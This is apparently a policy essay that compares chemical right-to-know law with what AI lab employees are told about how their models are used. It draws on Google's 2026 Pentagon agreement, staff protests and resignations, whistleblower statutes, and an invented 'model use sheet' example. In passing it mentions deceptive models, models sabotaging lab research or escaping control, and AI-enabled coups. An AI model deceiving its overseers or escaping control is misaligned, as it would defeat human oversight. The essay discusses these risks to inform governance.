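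Official warnings also came slowly once the link was known. NIOSH alerted employers in 2003. Unions petitioned for an emergency exposure limit in 2006, but OSHA did not issue one. OSHA did not publish guidance on what data sheets should say about diacetyl until 2007, seven years after the doctor's report, although suppliers have only three months to update a sheet. That same year, large popcorn makers announced that they would stop using diacetyl, amid publicity about a customer who had fallen ill after eating microwave popcorn daily for years.

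Data sheets still miss hazards that arise when people use a product. According to comments OSHA received on its 2024 revision, a hair-smoothing product formed formaldehyde, but neither its label nor its data sheet warned of this. Building trades unions submitted sheets for spray foams, epoxies and cement that did not separate the hazards of the product in the container from those of the reaction on site.

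### Has harm fallen?

No study appears to have shown that the Hazard Communication Standard reduced illness, injury or chemical exposure nationally. The figures people quote are forecasts or opinions.

In the best-known forecast, OSHA estimated in a fact sheet that the 2012 revision would prevent 43 deaths a year, and the Department of Labor added that it would also prevent 585 injuries and illnesses a year. Both agencies made these predictions before they could observe the effects of the new labels and sheets. For the 2024 revision, OSHA expected "modest improvements" in health and safety but said it could not quantify them. It estimated that businesses would save a net $29.8 million a year on compliance, a figure that does not include the value of any illnesses avoided.

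In GAO's survey, about 17% of employers believed that the standard had reduced injuries and illnesses, about 1% thought injuries had increased, and most saw no effect. These were the opinions only of employers who appeared to comply. Employers would notice a drop in chemical burns fairly quickly, but they could hardly notice a drop in cancers among former employees twenty years later.

Much better evidence would be difficult to get. OSHA extended the rule to whole sectors of the economy at once, which left few similar workplaces outside it for comparison. Many of the diseases linked to workplace chemicals take decades to appear and have other causes. A successful rule could even raise the number of recorded illnesses, since a worker who has learned that solvents cause headaches is more likely to report one. The rule could therefore have prevented a good deal of harm, or failed, without anyone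 being able to prove it.

### Who acts on the information

Some critics object that disclosure leaves workers to protect themselves from dangers they cannot control. A painter who learns that a hardener causes asthma can wear a respirator, if the shop provides a suitable one. The painter can't choose a different primer or install ventilation, and may not be able to afford to quit. At the popcorn factory, the remedy was to enclose the tanks and extract the vapour, which only the employer could do. The Hazard Communication Standard requires employers to explain a hazard but does not by itself require them to reduce it.

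This objection is right about workers, but employers read data sheets too. When an employer switches to a safer product because of a data sheet, workers benefit even if they never read it. In the GAO survey, about 30% of the employers who appeared to comply said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of something they read on a sheet. Over 56% reported a great or very great improvement in managers' awareness of hazards. OSHA wrote in 2004 that many employers compare data sheets before buying products.

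The 30% figure applies only to the 48% of employers who received sheets and met the three basic duties. If none of the other employers who received sheets replaced anything, the share of all recipients would be about 14%, still a substantial number of workplaces for a rule that mainly requires paperwork. But GAO relied on what employers told it and did not test whether the replacements were safer. After the popcorn cases, some flavour companies switched from diacetyl to the chemically similar 2,3-pentanedione, which later turned out to damage rats' airways too.

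*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) argues that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing organisation has reason to respond. Buying chemicals meets both conditions. A purchasing manager already has to choose a primer, and the manufacturer would rather change its formula than lose the sale.

Internal deployment at an AI lab has no equivalent of the purchasing manager, because no outside customer can read about a troubling use and buy elsewhere. Disclosure might still make managers reconsider a use they would have to describe to their own staff. But pressure on the lab would have to come mainly from employees, and in the chemical industry employees have had the least power to act on what they were told.

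## What can AI lab staff find out today, and what does the law entitle them to?

Employees can press a lab only about the uses of its technology they have heard of, and there is little systematic evidence of how much they hear. Most of what is known comes from people who resigned in protest, nearly all of them from Google. Their accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but they are not a representative sample of lab employees.

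The labs' published policies mostly cover raising concerns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its policy on this in 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went a little further in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic promised to share summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards with ordinary staff, leaving out highly sensitive material. These summaries are something like the hazard section of a safety data sheet, in that an engineer can learn from them what a model might be able to do, but not who is using it or what for.

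Nobody appears to have asked lab staff whether they can say what their work is used for, which is roughly the AI equivalent of the question NIOSH put to American industry in the 1970s. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about their employers' approach to AI. AIWI has developed another survey with Coventry University, for staff at six labs, that covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure.

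### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

The best-documented case began at Google in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from the project and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those prohibitions in February 2025. On 27 April 2026 it signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for any lawful government purpose.

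Staff had some warning. According to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, heard at an internal meeting in January that more military agreements were coming. In February the press reported that Google was close to a deal covering classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, posted about those reports in an internal discussion channel, and his message drew more than 125 approving reactions.

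*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is one person's account of the next two months, written by someone who resigned over the deal. Turner says that senior managers argued all through March that Google's leaders shared the staff's worries and would not sign on such terms. He circulated a memo predicting that they would sign. He also collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and spent his holiday drafting 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, but they never sent him an assessment.

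Just before the signing, more than 600 employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. They warned that, otherwise, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

At 11.45 at night, Turner learned from a Signal group that Google had signed the deal. He says the company never announced it internally. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* also reports that staff learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The closest thing to an announcement was a note from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, in a routine newsletter that Monday. Walker supported the industry's "consensus" on lawful use of AI but did not mention that a deal was coming.

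Transformer calls the news a complete surprise, which seems a little strong when 600 people had just written to Pichai about the negotiations. The timing and the terms were the surprise. Transformer cites a single DeepMind researcher for the claim that managers had promised to hold firm. That researcher may be Turner, so the article does not necessarily confirm his account. Two other people give partial support. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust the leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In a blog post quoted in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security who also resigned, wrote that top management simply decided such things without debating or communicating them inside the company.

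The terms were weaker than many staff had hoped. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable duty. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Turner saying that Google also committed to modify its safety filters when the government asks. That would change how the model behaves, and few of the people who built it could detect the change, apart from those who adjust the filters.

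Knowing more might have helped the staff make a more specific request. They knew enough in February to organise, and they lost, though their efforts had some effect. Turner persuaded Dean and several colleagues to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk after it refused similar terms. The New York Times reported in March that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. But the staff were arguing about press reports of a contract. Had they seen the words "should not" in a draft, they could have asked for "shall not", which an executive can take into a negotiation much more easily than a general plea to refuse.

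### Uses that Google cannot see

A right to be told by Google would give its staff only what Google knows. Turner infers that the Pentagon runs Gemini on servers in secure data centres with no connection back to the company, which fits what Google has said in public. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google's cloud division announced in May 2025 that a version of its service designed to run cut off from outside networks had approval for secret defence work, and that customers could use Gemini there. Anthropic has had the same difficulty. Turner notes that its chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

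Google is like a chemical manufacturer that has shipped the drum and must warn only about uses it knows of or can reasonably anticipate. Even by that standard, Google could have told its staff what the contract permits, which safeguards it had agreed to change, and that it would not be able to monitor the results. The lack of monitoring might have mattered most to safety staff. Turner argues that one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is for trained people to read its written reasoning, and he doubts that the military will have anyone trained to do it.

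### What Sofia Liguori did not know

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route power more efficiently through electricity grids. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she then knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli state. The companies had signed the contract in 2021, and journalists had published leaked training materials about its AI tools in 2022. Anyone who searched for Nimbus would have found it, but an engineer hired to work on power grids had no particular reason to search. New Jersey dealt with the same problem by making employers tell job applicants that the state's chemical surveys existed.

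Liguori learned about the contract's role in Gaza while on maternity leave. She says that when she returned in August 2025 and asked to discuss it in a team meeting, a senior manager refused. She began posting links to news articles in internal channels. By her account, those containing the word "genocide" were removed on the grounds that they broke a policy against aggressive language. Two months later, leaked documents revealed that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to tip off the Israeli government if a court or police force elsewhere ordered them to hand over its data. No amount of searching would have turned this up before the leak.

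Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticised the contract, resigned the same month. Liguori had signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement and feared that Google would sue her for speaking. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticise the company.

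Google maintains that it has adequate checks. It told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns, EconoTimes reports. It has also denied that its work for Israel is aimed at secret military tasks involving weapons or spying, according to Breese. There is some evidence that the reviews can affect decisions, since Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of one. But Google did not say whether staff learn what the reviewers looked at or decided. The channels for raising concerns were not much use to staff who heard about a contract only after the company had signed it.

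### What a lawsuit brought out

Like Google, other labs had contract terms that most of their staff had probably never read. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcement gave the companies' names, a ceiling of $200 million each, and a general aim of building AI systems that carry out national security tasks (CDAO, 2025).

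On 8 September 2026, the news site The Intercept (2026) published records it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, containing the original contracts and later amendments. The four labs had agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage" and decision-making, with applications ranging from logistics to warfighting. All four contracts provided for the lab and the military to share information with each other. Only one document, from OpenAI, covered use on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalents from the other companies.

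The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would turn down as few military requests as possible. This is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but The Intercept does not establish what OpenAI delivered. It is also unclear how many OpenAI employees knew about the request. The engineers assigned to the contract must have had some idea. A colleague who had spent a year teaching the ordinary model when to refuse could have learned of it from a news site, almost fourteen months after the contracts were announced.

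Even this late and partial disclosure happened only because the customer was a federal agency. When a lab uses a model for its own purposes, there may be no government file to request.

### Laws that protect speaking

American law has mainly protected employees who report illegal acts. For most people at the leading labs, the relevant statute is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this section forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, but does not cover a danger that breaks no law. Similarly, federal trade secret law has since 2016 let employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither provision would give much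 protection to someone who thinks a lawful military contract is dangerous.

Newer AI laws go further in some respects. The table compares them as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Whose disclosures it protects | Subjects it protects | Reports on internal use | What ordinary staff receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, to a state office | What the public can read |
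| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Nobody new, but state labour law covers employees, former employees and contractors | Under labour law, illegal acts and specific dangers to public health or safety | Close to California's, to a state office | What the public can read |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the Act | Little or nothing for purely internal use | Notice of certain AI systems used on them at work |
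| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, specific dangers, security weaknesses | None | Nothing |

### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its heavier duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

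Of all the provisions in these laws, SB 53's requirement that labs send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use is the closest to New Jersey's chemical surveys, although no source makes the comparison. Anyone, including a worker, could ask New Jersey for a survey, but SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law. A state emergency official may therefore read about a risk from a lab's internal deployment that most of the lab's engineers have never heard of. Even the official does not get a list of the lab's internal uses, because the requirement covers only assessments of catastrophic risk.

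The whistleblower protection is narrow too. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and Gantt notes that it is unclear who fits that description. Contractors and most other employees are not covered. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a Google employee worried about the Pentagon's lawful uses of Gemini could not rely on the catastrophic-risk clause.

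SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights. The larger companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Employees are entitled to these updates only after they report a concern.

### New York and Europe

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Legislators removed the whistleblower protection in an early draft, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Engineers who aren't on a safety team therefore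 have more protection in New York than in California, although they don't get any more information.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects many kinds of people, including job applicants, and sometimes those who go to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give the person who made it feedback within three months. As in California, only someone who has already made a report gets this feedback.

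The AI Act requires companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the market to assess their risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It covers internal deployment poorly because, according to its preamble, a company's own model does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover much of what Turner and Liguori objected to. Liguori worked in London, where neither the Act nor the directive protected her as an employee, though British law separately protects workers who disclose dangers to health or safety.

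One provision of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, such as one that monitors staff or allocates tasks. Like the chemical laws, it covers hazards to the workers themselves. An engineer at an AI lab could use it to find out that a model was grading her performance, but it would not entitle her to know that the same model was choosing targets for an army. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

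### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would fill the main gap in California's section 1102.5 by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security even if the company has broken no law. It would protect reports made to government officials or inside the company, but not to the media. Employees could not waive these rights by contract, so an agreement like the one Liguori signed would not prevent a protected report.

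Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, recommend the bill partly because it would impose "no affirmative obligations" on companies, which would only have to refrain from retaliating. This probably explains why the bill has support from both parties, but a company could comply fully while telling its staff nothing. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who help create a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. Their argument is persuasive for risks that show up in testing, but much weaker for risks that depend on who is using the model, as the Google case suggests.

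These laws therefore protect staff who speak up but give them almost no right to be told anything. There are three exceptions. Staff can read the published frameworks, as anyone can, people who have already made a report receive updates, and workers in Europe get notice of systems used on them. Turner would not have learned the terms of the Pentagon agreement from any of these, and Liguori would not have learned about Nimbus.

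### What staff and researchers have asked for

The "right to warn" letter of 2024, whose signers included people from Google DeepMind, did not ask companies to give staff more information. This was natural at the time, because OpenAI had been pressing people who left to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested shares. According to Gantt, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had about $1.7 million at stake.

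By April 2026 the demands had changed. In their letter, more than 600 Google employees called on the company to disclose its current Pentagon contracts in full and to create a standing ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate future military deals. A union bid at DeepMind's London office followed in May. Fortune (2026) reports that the union would cover about 1,000 staff and that the workers wanted Google to restore a commitment it had published after the Maven protests. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company valued constructive dialogue with employees and that the request was at a very early stage.

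Turner made the most detailed proposal, in the 25 pages that Google's policy staff did not answer. A seven-person review body would advise the chief scientist and the chief executive on government contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells the services, would hold two of the seats, and members would not review their own deals. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Its advice would be private, but a yearly transparency report to all of the company's AI staff would disclose whether the executives had overridden it. To abolish the body, the executives would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved findings that the company had broken the rules.

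The design is meant to give executives a reason to listen without publishing everything the reviewers see. Its weakness is that a yearly report could reach staff many months after a contract had taken effect, whereas a chemical's data sheet must arrive by the first shipment. Turner's report would also concentrate on cases where executives had ignored advice, so an engineer could read it every year and still not know about the uses that the reviewers had approved. And because the chief scientist would choose the reviewers, a compliant chief scientist could make the arrangement worthless, as Turner more or less accepts.

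All of these proposals grew out of disputes over government customers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives a reason to worry about internal deployment too. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that capable AI could remove this need. The danger grows if only a few leaders can use the strongest models, or if the models are loyal to those leaders, openly or in secret. Their recommended safeguards include more transparency about what models can do and how they are being used, so that a small group cannot keep this knowledge to itself. The Google staff expressed a similar fear in their letter to Pichai, writing that AI systems "can centralize power" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026).

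*AI-Enabled Coups* addresses its recommendations to AI developers and governments, and does not propose a right that ordinary employees could enforce. But its argument supports one. If the need for staff cooperation is a safeguard against the misuse of power, it works only while staff can tell what they are cooperating with. A summary sent to a state emergency office is therefore a poor substitute for telling the staff who would have to do the work.

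## What would staff be told about how a model is used?

The body shop's acetone can catch fire at about −20°C no matter who owns it or what they want it for, so the manufacturer can write nearly the whole data sheet without knowing who the customer is. A model's dangers depend much more on who is using it, for what, under which instructions and with what safeguards. A document that described only the model would leave out most of what Turner and Liguori wanted to know about Google's contracts.

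### Where the hazard lies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate the point with phishing emails. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest office emails do. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

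Their title goes a little too far. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. A model's capabilities are also somewhat like a chemical's flammability, because a lab can measure them before anyone has chosen a use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported a leap in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model. But the same ability helps both security teams fixing holes in their own software and intruders breaking into someone else's.

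Engineers in older fields judge safety in context, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" work typical of frontier AI, which is about whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The summaries that Anthropic promised its staff mostly cover upstream safety, but staff who want to know what their work is for need the downstream information.

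OSHA similarly wrote in 2012 that manufacturers are usually best placed to assess a chemical's intrinsic hazards, and that the employers who use it are best placed to judge the risk in their own workplaces. Every buyer of the same acetone gets the same safety data sheet, because OSHA told manufacturers in 1983 to cover all foreseeable exposures "rather than limiting the information on the basis of presumed use", as it recalled when explaining the 2024 revision.

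The 2024 revision's wording on "reasonably anticipated uses" narrows the gap between chemicals and models, but most of the gap remains. The rule covers chemical hazards and ignores users' intentions. The hair-smoothing product gives off formaldehyde for any stylist who follows the instructions, whatever the stylist's motives, and acetone's data sheet does not cover its use in arson. A customer also can't change acetone's properties, whereas a lab can change which tasks a model will perform by editing a page of text. For AI, staff would therefore need a sheet for each use rather than one for each product.

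### Why tell staff about dangers to other people?

The chemical standard covers workers who may themselves be "subjected" to a hazardous chemical, and harm outside the workplace is outside OSHA's remit. Misuse of a model mainly endangers people outside the lab. An engineer in San Francisco is in no more danger from a targeting system than anyone else in the city, and the people in real danger may live in another country. If the right to know belongs to those at risk, lab staff seem to have a weak claim to it.

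Community right-to-know laws are a partial precedent for telling staff how a model is used. Philadelphia's ordinance and New Jersey's Act gave information to people outside the factory, so legislators have already accepted that a company's duty to inform can extend to everyone exposed to the danger. But these laws told residents about dangers to themselves. Taken alone, they support telling the public about a model's uses and give employees no special claim to that information. New Jersey's surveys also went to fire and police departments, which is a better precedent for telling employees because those departments received the surveys largely so that they could act on them.

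Professional responsibility gives some staff a stronger claim to know how a model is used. Engineers' codes of ethics commonly put public safety first, and engineers cannot follow such a code without knowing what a design is for. However, most AI researchers hold no engineering licence, and a code that binds an engineer does not require the employer to disclose anything. Such codes also fit an engineer's own projects better than a deployment run by another team.

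Staff have their own interest in what they help to do, and Google employees said so eight years before the Pentagon agreement. In August 2018 most of them learned from the press that the company was building Dragonfly, a censored search service for China. Human Rights Watch (2018) cited reports that some employees feared they had been contributing to it unknowingly. About 1,400 signed a letter, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership* reprints in full. They wrote that they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions about our work, our projects, and our employment". They asked for enough transparency to allow each person "an individual ethical choice", an ethics review that included ordinary employees, and published assessments of three projects. One of the three was a version of Google's cloud cut off from outside networks. Defence customers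 can now use Gemini through this kind of service.

In an email quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*, the organisers objected that protesting against one project after another "assumes employees know about a project to begin with". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought that transparency early in a project could "cause issues", according to a company spokesperson.

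Almost everyone who builds a general-purpose model has this interest, because their work goes into all its uses. But a steelworker could say the same about steel, and the law has never entitled steelworkers to a list of customers. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives a reason to treat AI labs differently, arguing that the need for staff cooperation is itself a safeguard for everyone else. A legislator should probably base the right on public safety, and give it to staff because they are in a position to object. That would also justify covering office workers, whom the chemical standard excludes, since a contracts manager may be better placed to object than a researcher.

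### Adapting the chemical devices

Nobody appears to have proposed an AI version of the chemical standard's main devices, so the versions here are suggestions.

A lab's equivalent of the workplace chemical list would be a numbered list of every current use of its models, inside and outside the company. Employers may compile the chemical list for a whole workplace or for one work area. An AI lab should have a single company-wide list, because with separate team lists an engineer could still know nothing about another team's deployment. In its comments on the 2024 revision, the Department of Defense suggested letting employers refuse a worker copies of data sheets for chemicals the worker could not have encountered. OSHA declined because it had not proposed any change to that part of the rule. At an AI lab, such a limit would remove most of the value of the right to know.

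A lab with thousands of business customers could not write a sheet for each. The chemical standard allows one sheet for a group of mixtures with essentially the same ingredients and similar hazards. One sheet could likewise cover every customer that uses a standard model under the standard rules, and a customer would get its own entry when its model or rules differed. Labs must already keep track of which contracts contain some of these differences. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company agree to different restrictions with certain government customers.

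The label would become an on-screen marker next to the model's name in the tools that staff use to train and test it, with the deployment number, a line on the use, and a link to the full sheet. Only the people assigned to a customer would see a marker on that customer's customised copy, and they already know about the deployment, so the original model should also carry a marker listing the deployments built from it. The marker has to be short. OSHA kept hazards from later reactions off chemical labels partly because too many warnings can hide the ones that matter at that moment.

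Some uses would need no paperwork. A researcher who tries out a model for an afternoon could be exempt, like a worker who fills an acetone bottle for a single shift, as long as nobody else relies on the results.

The data sheet would become a model use sheet, a document about one model in one use. Existing AI documents do not quite serve this purpose. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts them into documents on data, models, systems and usage, but in the usage cards it describes, people acknowledge that AI helped produce a piece of content and take responsibility for it. *RiskRAG* (2025) discusses Risk Cards, which each describe how a single risk arises in particular uses, but their designers explicitly discourage tying them to specific models.

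Training could be brief. New staff would learn where the list is, how to read a sheet and how to ask for missing information. When a new kind of use began, such as the lab's first contract with a police force, the lab would explain it to staff.

Deadlines need the most change. Chemical rules allow six months to update a label and three to update a data sheet. Those limits are tolerable because acetone stays the same while knowledge about it grows, but someone can rewrite a model's instructions within hours. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report on internal deployments after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, and that reports triggered by changes depend on the lab noticing those changes.

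Even 90 days is too long for staff to wait for news of a decision. The lab should write a sheet before a use begins. If it plans to change the client, the purpose, the refusal rules or the safeguards, it should revise the sheet before the change takes effect, unless the change is an urgent security fix. New evidence of danger takes time to interpret, so the lab could have two weeks to add it.

### How this compares with an existing proposal

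Charnock and colleagues at MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, have drawn up a detailed list of what labs should tell the public and regulators about their internal deployments. The list's four categories would cover much of a model use sheet.

| Category | Examples from Charnock and colleagues | What a model use sheet would add |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; its share of the lab's computing power | Which abilities this use depends on |
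| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human steering; how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews | The client, the purpose and the contract's limits |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Safeguards that the lab removed or changed for this use |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many people have access and how senior they are; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Who approved this use and who can alter its instructions |

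The proposal needs these additions because Charnock and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that help to build other models and could sabotage that work or escape control. They define an internal deployment as a model doing "privileged tasks", which shape the lab's own research, development or infrastructure. This sensibly includes a public model that also writes training data for its successor, but it leaves out all use by outside customers and an executive's use of a model to plan a lobbying campaign or watch employees.

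They pick out four disclosures as especially valuable for the burden involved: the behaviour a lab monitors and how it would respond, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews. A lab could publish all four without revealing what it was using the model for. The researchers also considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had run, but gave this lower priority. Chemical law starts with a list of this kind. Charnock and colleagues expect compiling an inventory to be much of the work in their own scheme, so a lab that adopted the scheme would already have most of the list and could show it to staff with little extra effort.

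Their answer to secrecy is to publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR. Staff could reasonably get more than the summaries but less than the full details. They have signed confidentiality agreements and already know many of the company's secrets, but there are thousands of them, and some will leave for competitors.

Outsiders can hardly verify what a lab reports, a problem that Charnock and colleagues leave partly open. Showing the sheets to staff might also help with this, because someone who runs a lab's monitoring system would notice if a sheet described monitoring that did not exist.

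### An invented example

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a lab's public model, Heron, to translate, summarise and rank intercepted foreign messages. Heron refuses to work on documents marked secret or to help identify people from their private messages, so the lab sells the agency a retrained version with rewritten instructions.

The lab, the model and the figures are invented, but the arrangement has precedents. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announces models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that only people who work in classified settings may use. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the company's usual rules. These exceptions let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence but leave restrictions on disinformation and weapons in place.

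| Field | What all staff see | What the lab holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Number 214, in use since 2 March; sheet revised 9 June | Nothing |
| Client | A domestic intelligence agency | Its name and the office concerned |
| Purpose | Translating, summarising and ranking intercepted foreign messages for analysts | Countries, targets and operations |
| Forbidden uses | Choosing targets for weapons, spreading disinformation and monitoring people inside the country, with the contract's exact wording | The price and unrelated terms |
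| Model | Heron with extra training on intelligence documents | The training data and method |
| Changed refusal rules | Accepts documents marked secret; helps identify people from their messages | The full instructions and the exact triggers for a refusal |
| Control of the rules | The agency may request changes and the lab's policy chief decides; two requests so far, one granted | The text of the requests |
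| Human review | An analyst reads every summary before anyone acts on it, according to the agency | The agency's working methods |
| Monitoring | The lab cannot see requests or answers; the agency reports suspected misuse every three months | How the agency's filters work |
| Known dangers | Identified the wrong person in 4% of tests; could help find journalists' sources if the agency ignored the limits | The test questions and ways around the safeguards |
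| Not tested | Whether the extra training weakened other refusals | Nothing |
| Approval and questions | Who approved the use, how to object, and how to request a withheld field | The committee's private discussion |

An engineer who spent last year teaching Heron when to refuse would learn from this that the lab had undone part of her work, roughly for whom, and that no colleague could see the results. She would also see a gap in the testing that she could help fill, since she is probably the best person to check whether the other refusals still work.

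The row on who controls the rules can cover the most important term in a contract. Google's promise to change its safety filters on request became public through the press, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). With a model use sheet, staff at both companies would have known who controlled the filters before their company's contract took effect.

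Chemical right-to-know laws let a company hide an ingredient's name but not its hazards. That rule works less well here because the client's identity is part of the hazard. A tool that identifies people from their messages is more alarming when a secret police force uses it than when a coastguard does. The laws also let companies give a range in place of an ingredient's exact percentage, and a lab could similarly tell staff the client's category instead of its name. It would pick the narrowest category that fits from a fixed list, such as "domestic police", "foreign military" or "health service". Staff might still guess the client if its category had only a few possible members.

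A lab might object that describing the refusal rules helps the agency's adversaries. This is a fair reason to withhold the exact triggers, which someone could use to get round the safeguards, but a less convincing reason to hide that the rules have changed, since Anthropic has advertised such a change. Government secrecy is a firmer limit, because a lab cannot lawfully show classified details to staff without clearance. Some sheets would therefore contain less than this one, and staff would need a way to challenge the gaps.

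Suppose the agency asks to use the model on messages between foreigners and people inside the country. Under the chemical deadline, a lab that agreed in June could leave the sheet unchanged until September. Under the rule suggested here, staff would read about the new permission before it took effect, and anyone who objected could still ask for narrower wording, which Turner and his colleagues had no chance to do with "should not".

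### Who decides what is dangerous?

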